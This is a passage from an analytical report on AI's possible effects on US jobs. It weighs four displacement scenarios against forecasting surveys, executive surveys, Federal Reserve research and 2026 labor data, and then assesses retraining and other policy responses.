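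In the model, most of the fall in cognitive employment comes after 2027, which is too fast for employers to make many of the cuts just by not replacing people. They could do so if they spread the cuts evenly. A 21.5 percent fall over three and a half years averages about 0.6 percent a month, and about the same share of cognitive workers leave for unemployment each month in normal times.

#### What the extreme result depends on

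The starting values are based on data. In mid-2026, AI could affect about 14 percent of work, judging by how people use Claude, and Korinek and colleagues estimate from Census Bureau surveys that people used AI for about a tenth of that work. The 2030 values are assumptions, and some of the extreme ones have no precedent. Korinek and colleagues cite earlier research finding that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 and replaced about half of the automated tasks from 1987 to 2017. The extreme scenario assumes that new tasks replace none of the automated ones.

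Wages matter as much as job losses. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, if pay for cognitive work adjusts immediately, overall unemployment is only 3.1 percent, but cognitive wages end up 42 percent below where they would have been without AI. If pay adjusts very slowly, wages hold up and unemployment reaches 15.2 percent. The technology is the same in both cases, but only the second would qualify as massive displacement under a definition based on job losses, even though tens of millions of office workers would earn far less in the first.

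The extreme scenario changes nearly all of the other assumptions at once, so it is hard to tell which one contributes most to the job losses. Readers can test this with Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model.

The model leaves out some factors that would make the extreme scenario worse. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that it calculates output without accounting for whether people can afford to buy it. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also leave out advances in robotics. Another simplification probably makes unemployment look too high, because the model assumes that nobody retires early or goes back to school and that everyone who loses a job stays in the labor force.

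Anthropic sells AI, and a forecast that AI will transform the economy makes its product look good. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic says in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) that it is working to prevent or minimize displacement. The model isn't obviously tilted toward Amodei's prediction, however. Unemployment reaches the 10 to 20 percent range in only the extreme one of the three main scenarios, and Korinek and colleagues don't assign that scenario a probability.

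### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did ask for probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, so the answers should reflect more thought than those in an ordinary poll. But the researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and those who agreed to spend that long forecasting AI may not be typical.

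Participants first judged how far AI would advance by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do the work of all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents as cheaply and reliably as people do it today. Economists gave this case a 14 percent chance on average.

Participants then forecast the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent in January 2025. This rate falls when people give up looking for work, while the unemployment rate no longer counts them.

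| Economists' median forecast | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| All things considered | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 59.3% | 55.0% |

Participation falls even with slow progress, mainly because the population is aging, so Karger and colleagues isolate the effect of AI by comparing the slow and rapid cases. The difference in 2050 is 4.2 percentage points, or 11 million of the about 270 million people aged 16 and over. They round this down to 10 million.

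This is the source of headlines such as HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. The number applies only in a scenario that economists consider unlikely, and it builds up over about 25 years. It may also include people who retired early because AI had made them richer, so it isn't quite a count of lost jobs, although Karger and colleagues call it that.

The 2030 forecast is more relevant to a sudden shock. By then, the gap between slow and rapid progress is already 2.2 points, or about 6 million people. Economists also expect unemployment of 6 percent in the rapid case and 5 percent in the slow one. Together, the forecasts imply that about 7 million fewer people would have jobs in the rapid case than in the slow one, a loss not far below that of the 2008–2009 recession. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it shows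 that the 6 percent unemployment rate alone understates the job losses economists are forecasting.

The surveyed economists are still much less alarmed than the extreme scenario would suggest. The survey's rapid case includes robots as well as software, so its AI is in some ways more capable than that in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Yet the median economist expects annual growth of 3.3 percent in the late 2020s, while growth in the model reaches 15 percent. One reason is that Karger and colleagues told participants to consider that regulation or integration problems could delay the use of capable systems, whereas Korinek and colleagues assume that companies use them.

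The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives economists' 80 percent range for labor force participation in 2050 as 45.5 to 61 percent if progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues pooled the individual forecasts and found a 14.3 percent chance that participation would fall below 45 percent in that case. At today's population, that would take more than 40 million people out of the labor force.

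Multiplying this by the 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives about 2 percent, a crude estimate of how likely economists think it is that rapid AI progress will cause a collapse on that scale. That probability is low, but high for a disaster. The estimate doesn't cover collapses with slower AI progress, and the economists who consider rapid progress likely may also expect worse consequences.

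The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has advanced a lot since then, so the 14 percent may be out of date. Updating it might change the economic forecasts less than one would expect, because Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

### From capable AI to mass unemployment

The case for expecting massive displacement has five premises:

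1. AI can do a large share of paid cognitive work as well as people can, for less money.
2. Employers put it to use within a few years.
3. They use it in place of workers, because few tasks still need a person.
4. Customers don't buy enough extra output to keep those workers busy.
5. Other occupations, old or new, don't take in the displaced workers fast enough.

The argument depends on all five premises, but it is less fragile than it looks because they aren't independent. If AI becomes much more capable, employers have more reason to adopt it, fewer tasks need a person, and AI can also do more of the new jobs. Someone who guessed a probability for each premise separately and multiplied them would underestimate the chance that all five are true.

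The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reduces the debate to two questions: when AI will complete many work tasks reliably, and how strong the forces that create new jobs are. It counts Amodei and Korinek among the "alarmed", Daron Acemoglu among the "patient" and, with a qualification, David Autor among the "excited".

#### Can AI do the work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests the first premise directly. It uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Professionals had completed each project, typically in 11.5 hours and for $200. The researchers gave AI agents the same instructions and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

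In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent at high effort. Two other leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21 percent in the same comparison, so the top score isn't yet typical. Still, the 2025 result is no longer a good reason to dismiss the first premise.

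The score doesn't mean that AI can replace the same share of remote workers. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that required talking to people. Every project also came with complete instructions, whereas in many jobs the hard part is finding out what the client wants. But not every exclusion made the test easier for AI. They also left out back-end software development, because their platform couldn't easily display the results, and programming is one of the things AI does best.

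#### Will employers adopt it quickly?

The economists expect modest effects mainly because they expect slow adoption. In Karger and colleagues' survey, they pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Randall reports that The Conference Board makes a similar comparison. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Randall says the gains took about two decades to arrive, but US productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, about ten years after Solow's remark.

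Delay helps workers because retirements can absorb more of the cuts and young people have time to choose other careers. A loss of work that would cause mass unemployment over three years might cause very little if spread over twenty.

The Conference Board adds that AI's reach into cognitive work could make this transition faster. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but an office can start using AI on the computers it already has. The software company that He and colleagues studied went from writing almost none of its code with AI to writing most of it with AI within about a year. But an executive there demanded it, and programmers are unusually quick to adopt software. Hospitals and banks have regulators and old computer systems, and are responsible for costly mistakes. The premise of a fast transition is probably the most likely of the five to fail before 2030, but that may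 only postpone the job losses.

#### Will any tasks still need people?

Even the best agent fails at most of these projects, and the client doesn't know in advance which ones, so someone has to check them all. Where mistakes are expensive, checking can take up much of the time that AI saves.

Fortune reports that Amodei made a more general version of this point in May 2026. He argued that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent, which will expand to fill their whole day and make them about ten times as productive.

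The remaining tasks preserve the occupation, but they don't protect most of the people in it. If a firm has 100 employees and each becomes ten times as productive, it needs all of them only if customers want ten times as much. If customers want twice as much, it needs 20. Amodei doesn't seem to have found the remaining tasks entirely reassuring, since Fortune reports that his warnings grew stronger again the following month.

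The last 10 percent also has to remain work that AI can't do. In autumn 2025, one could reasonably have counted most projects in the Remote Labor Index as work that needed people.

#### Will demand grow enough?

The answer for a single occupation depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. A different objection to the fourth premise applies to the economy as a whole. If AI makes the country richer, somebody receives the extra income, and spending it creates jobs.

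Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario suggests that, contrary to a common argument, an economy that replaces its workers would not necessarily run out of customers. The labor share falls to 45 percent, but the economy is about a third larger, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Cognitive workers' total pay is 31 percent lower, while other workers' total pay is higher by nearly the same dollar amount. The whole increase in national income goes to the owners of capital, who can spend or invest it.

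The greater danger is in the timing. A laid-off analyst cuts back on restaurants and home repairs immediately, while the investor who profits may save the money or put it into data centers that take years to build. Restaurants then lay off waiters, who also cut back. Ordinary recessions deepen this way, but Korinek and colleagues' model can't produce the effect. Government spending and lower interest rates could counteract it, as they partly did in 2009 and 2020. So weak demand probably couldn't cause permanent mass unemployment by itself, but it could turn a hard transition into a severe recession.

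#### Will other jobs take people in?

History is evidence against the fifth premise. Technology has destroyed jobs for two centuries without leaving most people idle, because new kinds of work appeared. Nobody in 1950 could have named many of today's occupations, so being unable to name the jobs of 2050 is only weak evidence that there won't be any.

But earlier machines could do only particular tasks, so a spreadsheet couldn't learn the new jobs that spreadsheets created. Anthropic's policy framework describes AI as a possible "general substitute for human labor". If that is right, companies could give new cognitive tasks to AI from the start, which is the best argument for the extreme scenario's assumption that no new human tasks appear. That still assumes a lot for the next few years, because an AI that fails at most freelance projects isn't yet a general substitute. Even very good systems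 would leave people some work supervising them and taking responsibility for the results.

Displaced workers could also move into existing jobs that AI can't do. In the extreme scenario, employment outside cognitive work grows by about 13 percent in three and a half years, and wages there rise fast enough to attract almost anyone. Unemployment still triples because the people looking for work can't do the jobs on offer. Most of them could presumably learn in time, so the model is better evidence of a painful decade than of permanently high unemployment.

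That reasoning fails if machines take over the physical jobs too. In the survey's rapid case, robots can assist in any home or factory, and economists expect the share of workers in skilled trades and industry to fall to 8 percent by 2050. They expect growth in care and service work to offset this, bringing it to 57 percent of the labor force. AI experts expect that share to be about 50 percent, and the general public expects 42 percent. The outcome depends partly on whether people will still want a human nurse or hairdresser when a robot is as good and costs less, a choice no one has had to make so far.

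## Which scenario the data fit so far

The US had not experienced massive displacement by November 2026, when unemployment was 4.0 percent. Choosing among the other three scenarios is harder, partly because an economy can be in more than one of them at once.

### Overlaps and gaps

Suppose an insurance company gives AI to its underwriters, who decide what to charge for each policy, and to its claims clerks. The underwriters handle more policies and earn more. The company now needs only half of its clerks, so it lays off the rest, and most of the savings go to shareholders. The underwriters' experience fits the augmentation scenario, the clerks' fits the disruption scenario, and the shareholders' fits the scenario in which owners get most of the gains. If most companies were like this one, all three scenarios would describe the country correctly.

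In testimony to the Senate banking committee, Rinehart (2026) argued that the workers AI could most easily replace are not the ones who benefit from it.

Only gradual augmentation and massive displacement clearly exclude each other, and only as descriptions of the whole country at the same time. The scenario that fits 2026 may not fit 2030. Gradual augmentation could lead to displacement if the clerks use AI as an assistant for two years while their managers learn which claims it handles reliably, and then lose those claims to it. Gains that begin in a few banks and software companies may also spread as competitors copy them, so the early years of gradual augmentation could look a lot like concentrated gains.

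The four scenarios also leave out some plausible outcomes, most obviously that AI has little effect on the economy. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes Daron Acemoglu's 2024 view that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from the tasks AI models were then meant to perform. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, cite two estimates that show how much economists disagree. Acemoglu puts the gain in US productivity at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Briggs and Kodnani, writing for Goldman Sachs in 2023, thought generative AI could raise annual productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points for ten years, which comes to about 16 percent. Acemoglu measures output relative to both labor and capital, while Goldman measures output per hour, but this difference explains little of the gap.

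Acemoglu's calculation uses Hulten's theorem, under which the gain to the whole economy roughly equals the share of the economy AI affects times the cost saving on that share. If AI cuts costs by 15 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy, the total gain is 0.75 percent. The result is small because both inputs are small, and both depend on what AI can do and how much people use it. Slow adoption is still a good reason to expect little effect, at least for the next few years, but AI's limitations no longer are, because AI has improved so much since 2024.

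The four scenarios also leave out other possible outcomes. Pay for office work could collapse with hardly any rise in unemployment, as it does in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario when wages adjust immediately. The investment boom could end in the recession that Warsh described. Or AI could make the economy grow very fast while nearly everyone keeps working, which would be a faster change than gradual augmentation and a better outcome than the other three scenarios.

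### What each scenario predicts

Randall's account includes no measurable predictions for the scenarios. The predictions below follow from the scenarios' definitions and the economics in the earlier sections. A case in which AI has little effect is added for comparison.

| Scenario | Total employment | Differences between occupations | Wages | Labor share | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
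| Gradual augmentation | Steady or rising | Small | Rise for most workers | Roughly steady | Rises slowly in many industries |
| Concentrated gains | Roughly steady | Small in employment, large in pay | Rise mainly for the winners | Falls if the winners are owners | Rises fast in a few industries |
| Uneven disruption | Steady or slightly down | Large, with some shrinking and others growing | Fall or lag where jobs disappear | Could go either way | Rises, especially where jobs disappear |
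| Massive displacement | Falls sharply | Large, but growth can't make up for the losses | Fall for work AI can do | Falls a lot | Rises very fast |
| Little effect | Follows its earlier trend | Follow earlier trends | Follow their earlier trend | Follows its earlier trend | Follows its earlier trend |

Total employment can distinguish massive displacement from the other four rows, but it is of little help in distinguishing those four from one another. That requires data on which occupations and industries are changing. A falling labor share fits at least two scenarios, and the labor share was already falling long before chatbots existed.

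Each prediction also assumes that nothing else is happening to the economy. In 2026 a great deal else was happening.

### How many firms use AI

None of the scenarios can develop much unless employers use AI. According to Randall, the Conference Board reported that about 18 percent of US firms and 41 percent of US workers were using it at the end of 2025. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 percent of firms overall, and 78 percent of US firms, were using it at about the same time.

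The 18 percent comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Allen (2026) reports the same figure for the end of 2025 in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*. According to Gowder's summary of the note, more than 20 percent of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026. Allen also used a survey of individuals, the Real-Time Population Survey, which may be the source of the 41 percent.

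Survey estimates of AI use can differ widely depending on whether they count firms or people. For example, a town might have nine shops that employ five people each and a hospital that employs 455. If only the hospital uses AI, and 40 percent of its staff use it, then 10 percent of the town's employers use AI, 91 percent of the town's workers have an employer that does, and 36 percent use it themselves.

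The Census figure gives every firm equal weight, while Yotzov and colleagues give more weight to firms with more employees in three of their four countries, including the US. Large firms use AI more, so this raises the result, but it can't explain the whole difference. In February 2024 the Census survey found AI in 5 percent of businesses, or 9 percent when weighted by employment. If weighting had the same proportional effect at the end of 2025, it would raise the Census figure from 18 percent to about 32 percent, still far below 78 percent.

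Much of the rest probably comes from how the questions were worded. Yotzov and colleagues showed executives a list of technologies that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, and counted a firm if it used any of them. Only 41 percent of firms across the four countries used language models to generate text. (The match with the 41 percent of US workers is a coincidence.) Seeing a list also reminds people of technologies they might not otherwise think of as AI. And a firm that uses AI occasionally could truthfully answer no when asked about the last two weeks.

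Neither number is much use for a question about jobs unless we also know how heavily firms rely on AI. The figures also change quickly. In the executive survey, the share of UK firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent in less than a year. In the Census survey, about 36 percent of businesses in Denver and Phoenix were using AI by late 2026, so the national figure of 18 percent is probably well out of date.

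### What executives see and expect

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and Macquarie University ran the national surveys, which asked the same questions. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone and don't pay them. This matters because paid online surveys of rare groups can attract impostors, who made up as much as 80 percent of respondents in one study.

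The executives reported how AI had changed their companies' headcount and sales per employee over the past three years, and how they expected it to change them over the next three. They chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5 percent to a rise of more than 5 percent. The researchers converted the answers to numbers by counting a large change as 7.5 percent and a small one as 2.5 percent. In December they put the same questions about jobs and productivity to about 3,000 people in the US, most of them employees.

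| Average effect of AI on the respondent's firm | Past three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, executives in all four countries | about zero | −0.7% |
| Employment, US executives | −0.1% | −1.2% |
| Employment, US employees | somewhat positive | +0.5% |
| Productivity, executives in all four countries | +0.3% | +1.4% |
| Productivity, US executives | about +0.3% | +2.3% |
| Productivity, US employees | somewhat positive | +0.9% |

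About nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment over the past three years, and about nine in ten said the same about productivity. This is fairly strong evidence against massive displacement up to the end of 2025, because executives would notice if they had replaced a tenth of their staff with software. It is weaker evidence against small effects. If a company hired three people in a year when it would have hired five without AI, its finance chief may not realize that AI made a difference.

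Executives expect AI to affect employment more in the next three years than it has so far, but 63 percent still expect no effect. About 26 percent expect AI to reduce employment, including 8 percent who expect a cut of more than 5 percent. UK executives who expected cuts said that about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people rather than more people leaving. The studies of young workers have found this pattern already.

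The abstract compares the employees' +0.5 percent with the executives' −0.7 percent, a gap of 1.2 points. But the employees are all American, and the gap between them and US executives, the better comparison, is 1.7 points. The executives may seem more trustworthy because they make the hiring decisions.

 

But executives' ordinary forecasts are only moderately accurate. Yotzov and colleagues compared executives' predictions for sales and employment with what happened a year later. In one of the two countries they checked, when one firm's executive predicted growth 10 percentage points higher than another's, that firm typically grew only about 5 points more. Predicting the effect of a new technology over three years is harder.

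Yotzov and colleagues convert the −0.7 percent into about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028 across the four countries, which looks too low by their own numbers. Their average weights each country by its number of responses, so the US gets roughly a sixth of the weight, although it has more workers than the other three combined. A 1.2 percent cut would eliminate almost 2 million jobs in the US alone if it applied to all of the roughly 165 million workers there. However, the survey can't include jobs at companies that don't exist yet, or jobs created when people spend the extra income AI brings.

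Even 2 million jobs over three years would be far from massive displacement. But executives gave these answers around the end of 2025, before most of the past year's progress in AI.

### What the Federal Reserve's economists found

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve published a staff review of the evidence by Carollo, Crane and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. Most of the analysis dates from June, so it describes the economy of early 2026. The conclusions are the economists' own rather than the Fed's.

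Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had small and somewhat mixed effects on the labor market. They see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is probably still to come. They also think AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI.

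They find much clearer effects on investment and prices. Spending on data centers has surged. Memory chips and software have become more expensive, and together these increases have raised headline inflation. For a worker whose job AI hasn't affected, the main effect so far may be a slightly higher cost of living, which none of the four scenarios includes.

Other research from the Federal Reserve system supports the same conclusion. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the more exposed industries, such as finance and information, but the trends in all three groups had been fairly consistent over time. If AI were responsible for the faster growth, the gap should have widened after 2022. They describe the US as in a "buildout phase" rather than at the start of broad displacement.

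*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a small set of industries accounts for most of the productivity pickup since late 2022. This pattern resembles concentrated gains, but it may have a cause other than AI. Although industries that use AI more have had faster productivity growth, AI adoption explains little of the pickup.

In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. Executives believed AI had made their firms more productive, though the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than cutting costs. This is the best sign of gradual augmentation in the national evidence, because a firm that uses AI to sell more has less reason to shed workers.

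### The latest official figures

CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. A single month's figure is very weak evidence, because the survey's margin of error is more than 100,000 jobs and the figures can be revised. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that revisions took 78,000 jobs off the totals for September and October.

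A full year of data is more informative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures below come from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), except the employed share for 2025, which is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Labor force participation | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Share of adults with a job | 59.7% | 59.3% |
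| Growth in hourly pay over 12 months | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The unemployment rate fell by half a percentage point over the year, but the share of adults with jobs fell too. Unemployment fell because people left the labor force. An aging population would have this effect, and so would lower immigration, since immigrants are more likely than average to be of working age. AI could also contribute if graduates gave up looking for office jobs, but the totals can't show whether this happened.

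Immigration also changes what counts as weak hiring. Payrolls grew by an average of 47,000 a month from September to November. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker said this is enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is near zero. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, said that job creation and labor force growth had both already been near zero in 2025. Slow job growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is displacing workers, and low unemployment is weaker evidence against displacement than it would be if the labor force were growing normally.

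Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is how much it would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued, so the actual increase over the three months was about 0.9 percent. Quarterly rates vary a lot. The second quarter's was only 1.4 percent when the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first reported it. The increase over a full year, 2.1 percent according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is a better guide.

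The third-quarter release also contains a hint about the labor share. Unit labor costs, which are what businesses pay workers for each unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent. The labor share equals unit labor costs divided by the price of a unit of output:

labor share = (pay per hour / output per hour) / price

If businesses' prices rose at all during the quarter, the labor share must have fallen, and it was already at a record low in the second quarter. A falling labor share fits concentrated gains, but it would happen whenever productivity rises faster than pay, whatever the cause. The Fed's economists don't think AI is the main cause of the productivity growth.

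### The Solow paradox

The Conference Board says the missing effects may be late, as the gains from computers were when Solow made his remark in 1987.

One explanation economists give for such delays is that companies have to reorganize before they benefit from a new technology, and official statistics mostly ignore the value of that work. Suppose a firm with 100 employees, each producing one unit of output, takes five of them off their usual jobs for a year to redesign its processes around AI. Measured output falls to 95 units for the same number of hours worked, so the firm looks 5 percent less productive. If the new processes then raise output to 110 units, productivity appears to jump by almost 16 percent, although it is really only 10 percent higher than before the redesign. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of its graph.

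Soto and colleagues point out that measurement is also a problem. In many services, statisticians infer output from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to draft the same contracts and charges 20 percent less, its revenue falls, and the firm can appear to have produced less unless statisticians record the price cut correctly.

One weakness in the comparison with computers is that AI has spread faster. Fruits and Stout (2026) report in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that nearly 40 percent of US adults under 65 were using AI tools by late 2024, a faster pace than that of personal computers or the internet at comparable stages. AI can also do some of the reorganizing, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's records. Both differences suggest a shorter delay than computers had.

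There is also a simpler explanation for the small effects, which is that people weren't using AI very much. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, US workers spent an average of 1.8 hours a week using it, including those who didn't use it at all. That is about 5 percent of an average working week. If AI makes people 20 percent more productive during those hours, as in the better early experiments, total output rises by 1 percent. Spread over three years, that is about 0.3 percent a year, which would be hard to see in statistics that swing from 1.4 to 3.6 percent between quarters. No paradox is needed to explain it. (Hours of use will become a worse measure as more people hand tasks to agents and do something else while they run.)

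The present situation also differs slightly from the one Solow described. Productivity has been growing faster than before the pandemic, and the puzzle is that so little of this growth seems to come from AI.

The biggest problem with the comparison is that people can use it to excuse any disappointing result. If AI had no effect on productivity until 2035, someone could still say the gains were coming. And even if someone predicted the timing correctly, the effect on jobs would still be uncertain. The computer boom of the late 1990s came with low unemployment, but a delayed AI boom could bring any of the four scenarios.

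### What the data favor

The data so far best fit a mild form of gradual augmentation, with uneven disruption for young people seeking office jobs and for a few occupations such as call center work. Most executives see no change in their workforce, unemployment is low, and firms that benefit from AI seem to be using it mainly to do more business.

The little-effect scenario fits the data almost as well as gradual augmentation. If AI is adding only a few tenths of a percentage point a year to productivity, that gain can't be distinguished from zero in the national figures. The main reasons to prefer gradual augmentation are the experiments, in which AI clearly helped people work faster, and the rapid growth in AI use.

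The concentrated-gains scenario is harder to judge. Large firms use AI more. A few industries account for most of the productivity pickup, and the labor share is at a record low, but neither trend has been strongly linked to AI yet. The main study that found AI holding down wages has a fragile result. New technologies also usually start in a few places, so the evidence would look much the same if the gains were about to spread.

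The data so far don't fit massive displacement, but that is a weak reason to rule it out later. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, most of the fall in office employment comes after 2027. Their modest and extreme scenarios start from the same economy in mid-2026, so a quiet labor market this year is very little evidence for one over the other.

Soto and colleagues list three developments that might signal a broader change: a lasting shift in employment among groups exposed to AI, a link between AI investment and productivity gains, and a widening productivity gap between more and less exposed industries. The table adapts these for choosing among the scenarios.

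| Reading that lasts a year or more | What it would favor |
|---|---|
| Productivity speeds up in exposed industries and employment there holds steady | Gradual augmentation over little effect |
| AI use spreads widely, but productivity and pay rise only in the same few industries | Concentrated gains |
| Experienced workers' employment falls in exposed occupations and grows elsewhere | Uneven disruption |
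| Unemployed office workers take much longer to find jobs, and more people aged 25 to 54 leave the labor force | Massive displacement |

The age limits in the last row matter because overall participation is already falling for other reasons. It dropped to 61.4 percent in July 2026, slightly below the 2030 rate that economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected if AI progress was slow. People aged 25 to 54 are mostly too young to retire, so a fall in their participation would be harder to blame on aging.

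Layoffs are the figure most people watch, but if employers make most of their cuts by not hiring, job openings will fall first.

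## What employers, governments and educators could do under each scenario

According to Randall, Young argues that AI is advancing too fast for companies and policymakers to wait until they can see its effects on jobs, so they should "prepare for each possibility". But money spent preparing for one possibility isn't available for the others. For example, a company might prepare for gradual augmentation by training its clerks to work with AI, but most of that training would be wasted if it soon needed no clerks.

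Randall writes that the report makes three recommendations for leaders, but their content is unconfirmed. The Conference Board's advice from two years earlier is better documented.

### The Conference Board's advice in 2024

In April 2024, The Conference Board published *Future-Proofing the Workforce for the AI Era*, with recommendations for government, educators and business:

- Governments should expand training and apprenticeships, help displaced workers retrain and find jobs, and fund AI research, including research on technology that complements people. Federal investment should reach every region, so that new technology clusters can offer jobs to displaced workers.
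- Schools and colleges should teach more STEM subjects, and recognize "stackable" credentials, which are short qualifications that add up to a larger one.
- Companies should work out which roles AI will change, find the gaps in their employees' skills, and pay for training to fill them.

Nearly all of this advice assumes that people with the right skills will find work. That was a natural assumption in early 2024, when The Conference Board was worried about a severe labor shortage and hoped AI would relieve it. The advice suits gradual augmentation and a slow version of uneven disruption. It would help little under massive displacement, because the main recommendations include training and job matching for people who lose their jobs, but no money to live on.

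The Conference Board's emphasis on STEM looks riskier now than it did in 2024. Its index rates STEM work as far more exposed to AI than manual trades, and young people have since had trouble getting hired in exposed occupations. A student who followed the advice in 2024 could graduate into a shrinking field in 2028. But if AI's gains concentrate in technical jobs, training more people for those jobs would spread the gains.

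Research on technology that complements people could make gradual augmentation more likely, while the other measures on the list help people cope with whatever AI does to jobs.

### How far employers have prepared

Few companies have a complete plan for AI's impact. *Only 11% of firms have fully planned for AI impact* (Mitchell, 2026) describes research from November in which the Conference Board surveyed 775 leaders in several countries and interviewed 35.

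| Has the organization built AI into its workforce and financial plans? | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| Yes, across the whole organization | 11% |
| Yes, for some functions, roles, units or places | 35% |
| No, but it is discussing what AI means for its workforce | 34% |
| No, and it isn't assessing this yet | 13% |

The 11 percent figure measures how much planning companies have done, not how well prepared their workers are. A company that has scheduled layoffs in every department through 2028 would count as having fully integrated AI into its workforce plan, even if it has done nothing to prepare its workers.

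Over the next two years, 39 percent of leaders think AI will slightly reduce full-time employment at their organization and 8 percent expect a significant reduction, while only 5 percent expect an increase. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues a year earlier, about 26 percent of executives expected AI to reduce employment over three years. Executives may have become more pessimistic as AI improved, but differences in the surveys' respondents and questions may explain part of the gap.

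Training has fallen behind too. In a survey of nearly 1,300 workers worldwide, which The Conference Board reported in July 2026, about 55 percent used generative AI or AI agents at least weekly, but only 33 percent had taken part in AI training from their employer in the previous six months. So at least 22 percent of the workers surveyed were using AI regularly without recent training from their employer. Twenty-eight percent said their employer offered no AI training, and this group may overlap with the 22 percent.

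Existing training mostly prepares people for the jobs they already have. The Conference Board found that many organizations teach basic skills such as writing prompts, but few prepare workers to move into different roles. Companies are therefore best prepared for gradual augmentation, the scenario that needs the least preparation.

In the survey, workers who trusted their employer to help them adapt were much more likely to expect AI to improve their jobs. The Conference Board advises companies to build that trust, but the survey can't show that good training creates it. People in secure jobs may both trust their employers more and fear AI less.

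### Which measures suit which scenario

The judgments in this table follow from the economics of each scenario and the evidence on each measure. They aren't The Conference Board's.

| Measure | Gradual augmentation | Concentrated gains | Uneven disruption | Massive displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for the current job | Helps most | Helps firms that lag behind | Helps those who keep their jobs | Mostly wasted |
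| Retraining for a new occupation | Mostly wasted | Helps people enter the winning fields | Helps most | Too small, with too few openings |
| Job redesign | Helps | Helps firms that lag behind | Prevents some cuts | Too small |
| Support for entry-level hiring | Rarely needed | Opens the winning fields to beginners | Helps | Too small |
| Unemployment insurance | Rarely needed, costs little | Rarely needed, costs little | Helps during the job search | Vital, but benefits end too soon |
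| Wage insurance | Rarely needed, costs little | Little help | Helps most | Too small, with too few jobs to take |
| Better labor data | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps if the data arrive in time |

### Retraining

Retraining can mean a two-hour course on a new tool or two years of nursing school. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that more than 70 percent of US workers, about ten times the share who may need a new occupation, will have to reinvent their work to some degree because new tasks may take up more than 15 percent of their time. Most workers therefore need short, cheap courses, although the smaller group in the most trouble needs expensive programs that can take years.

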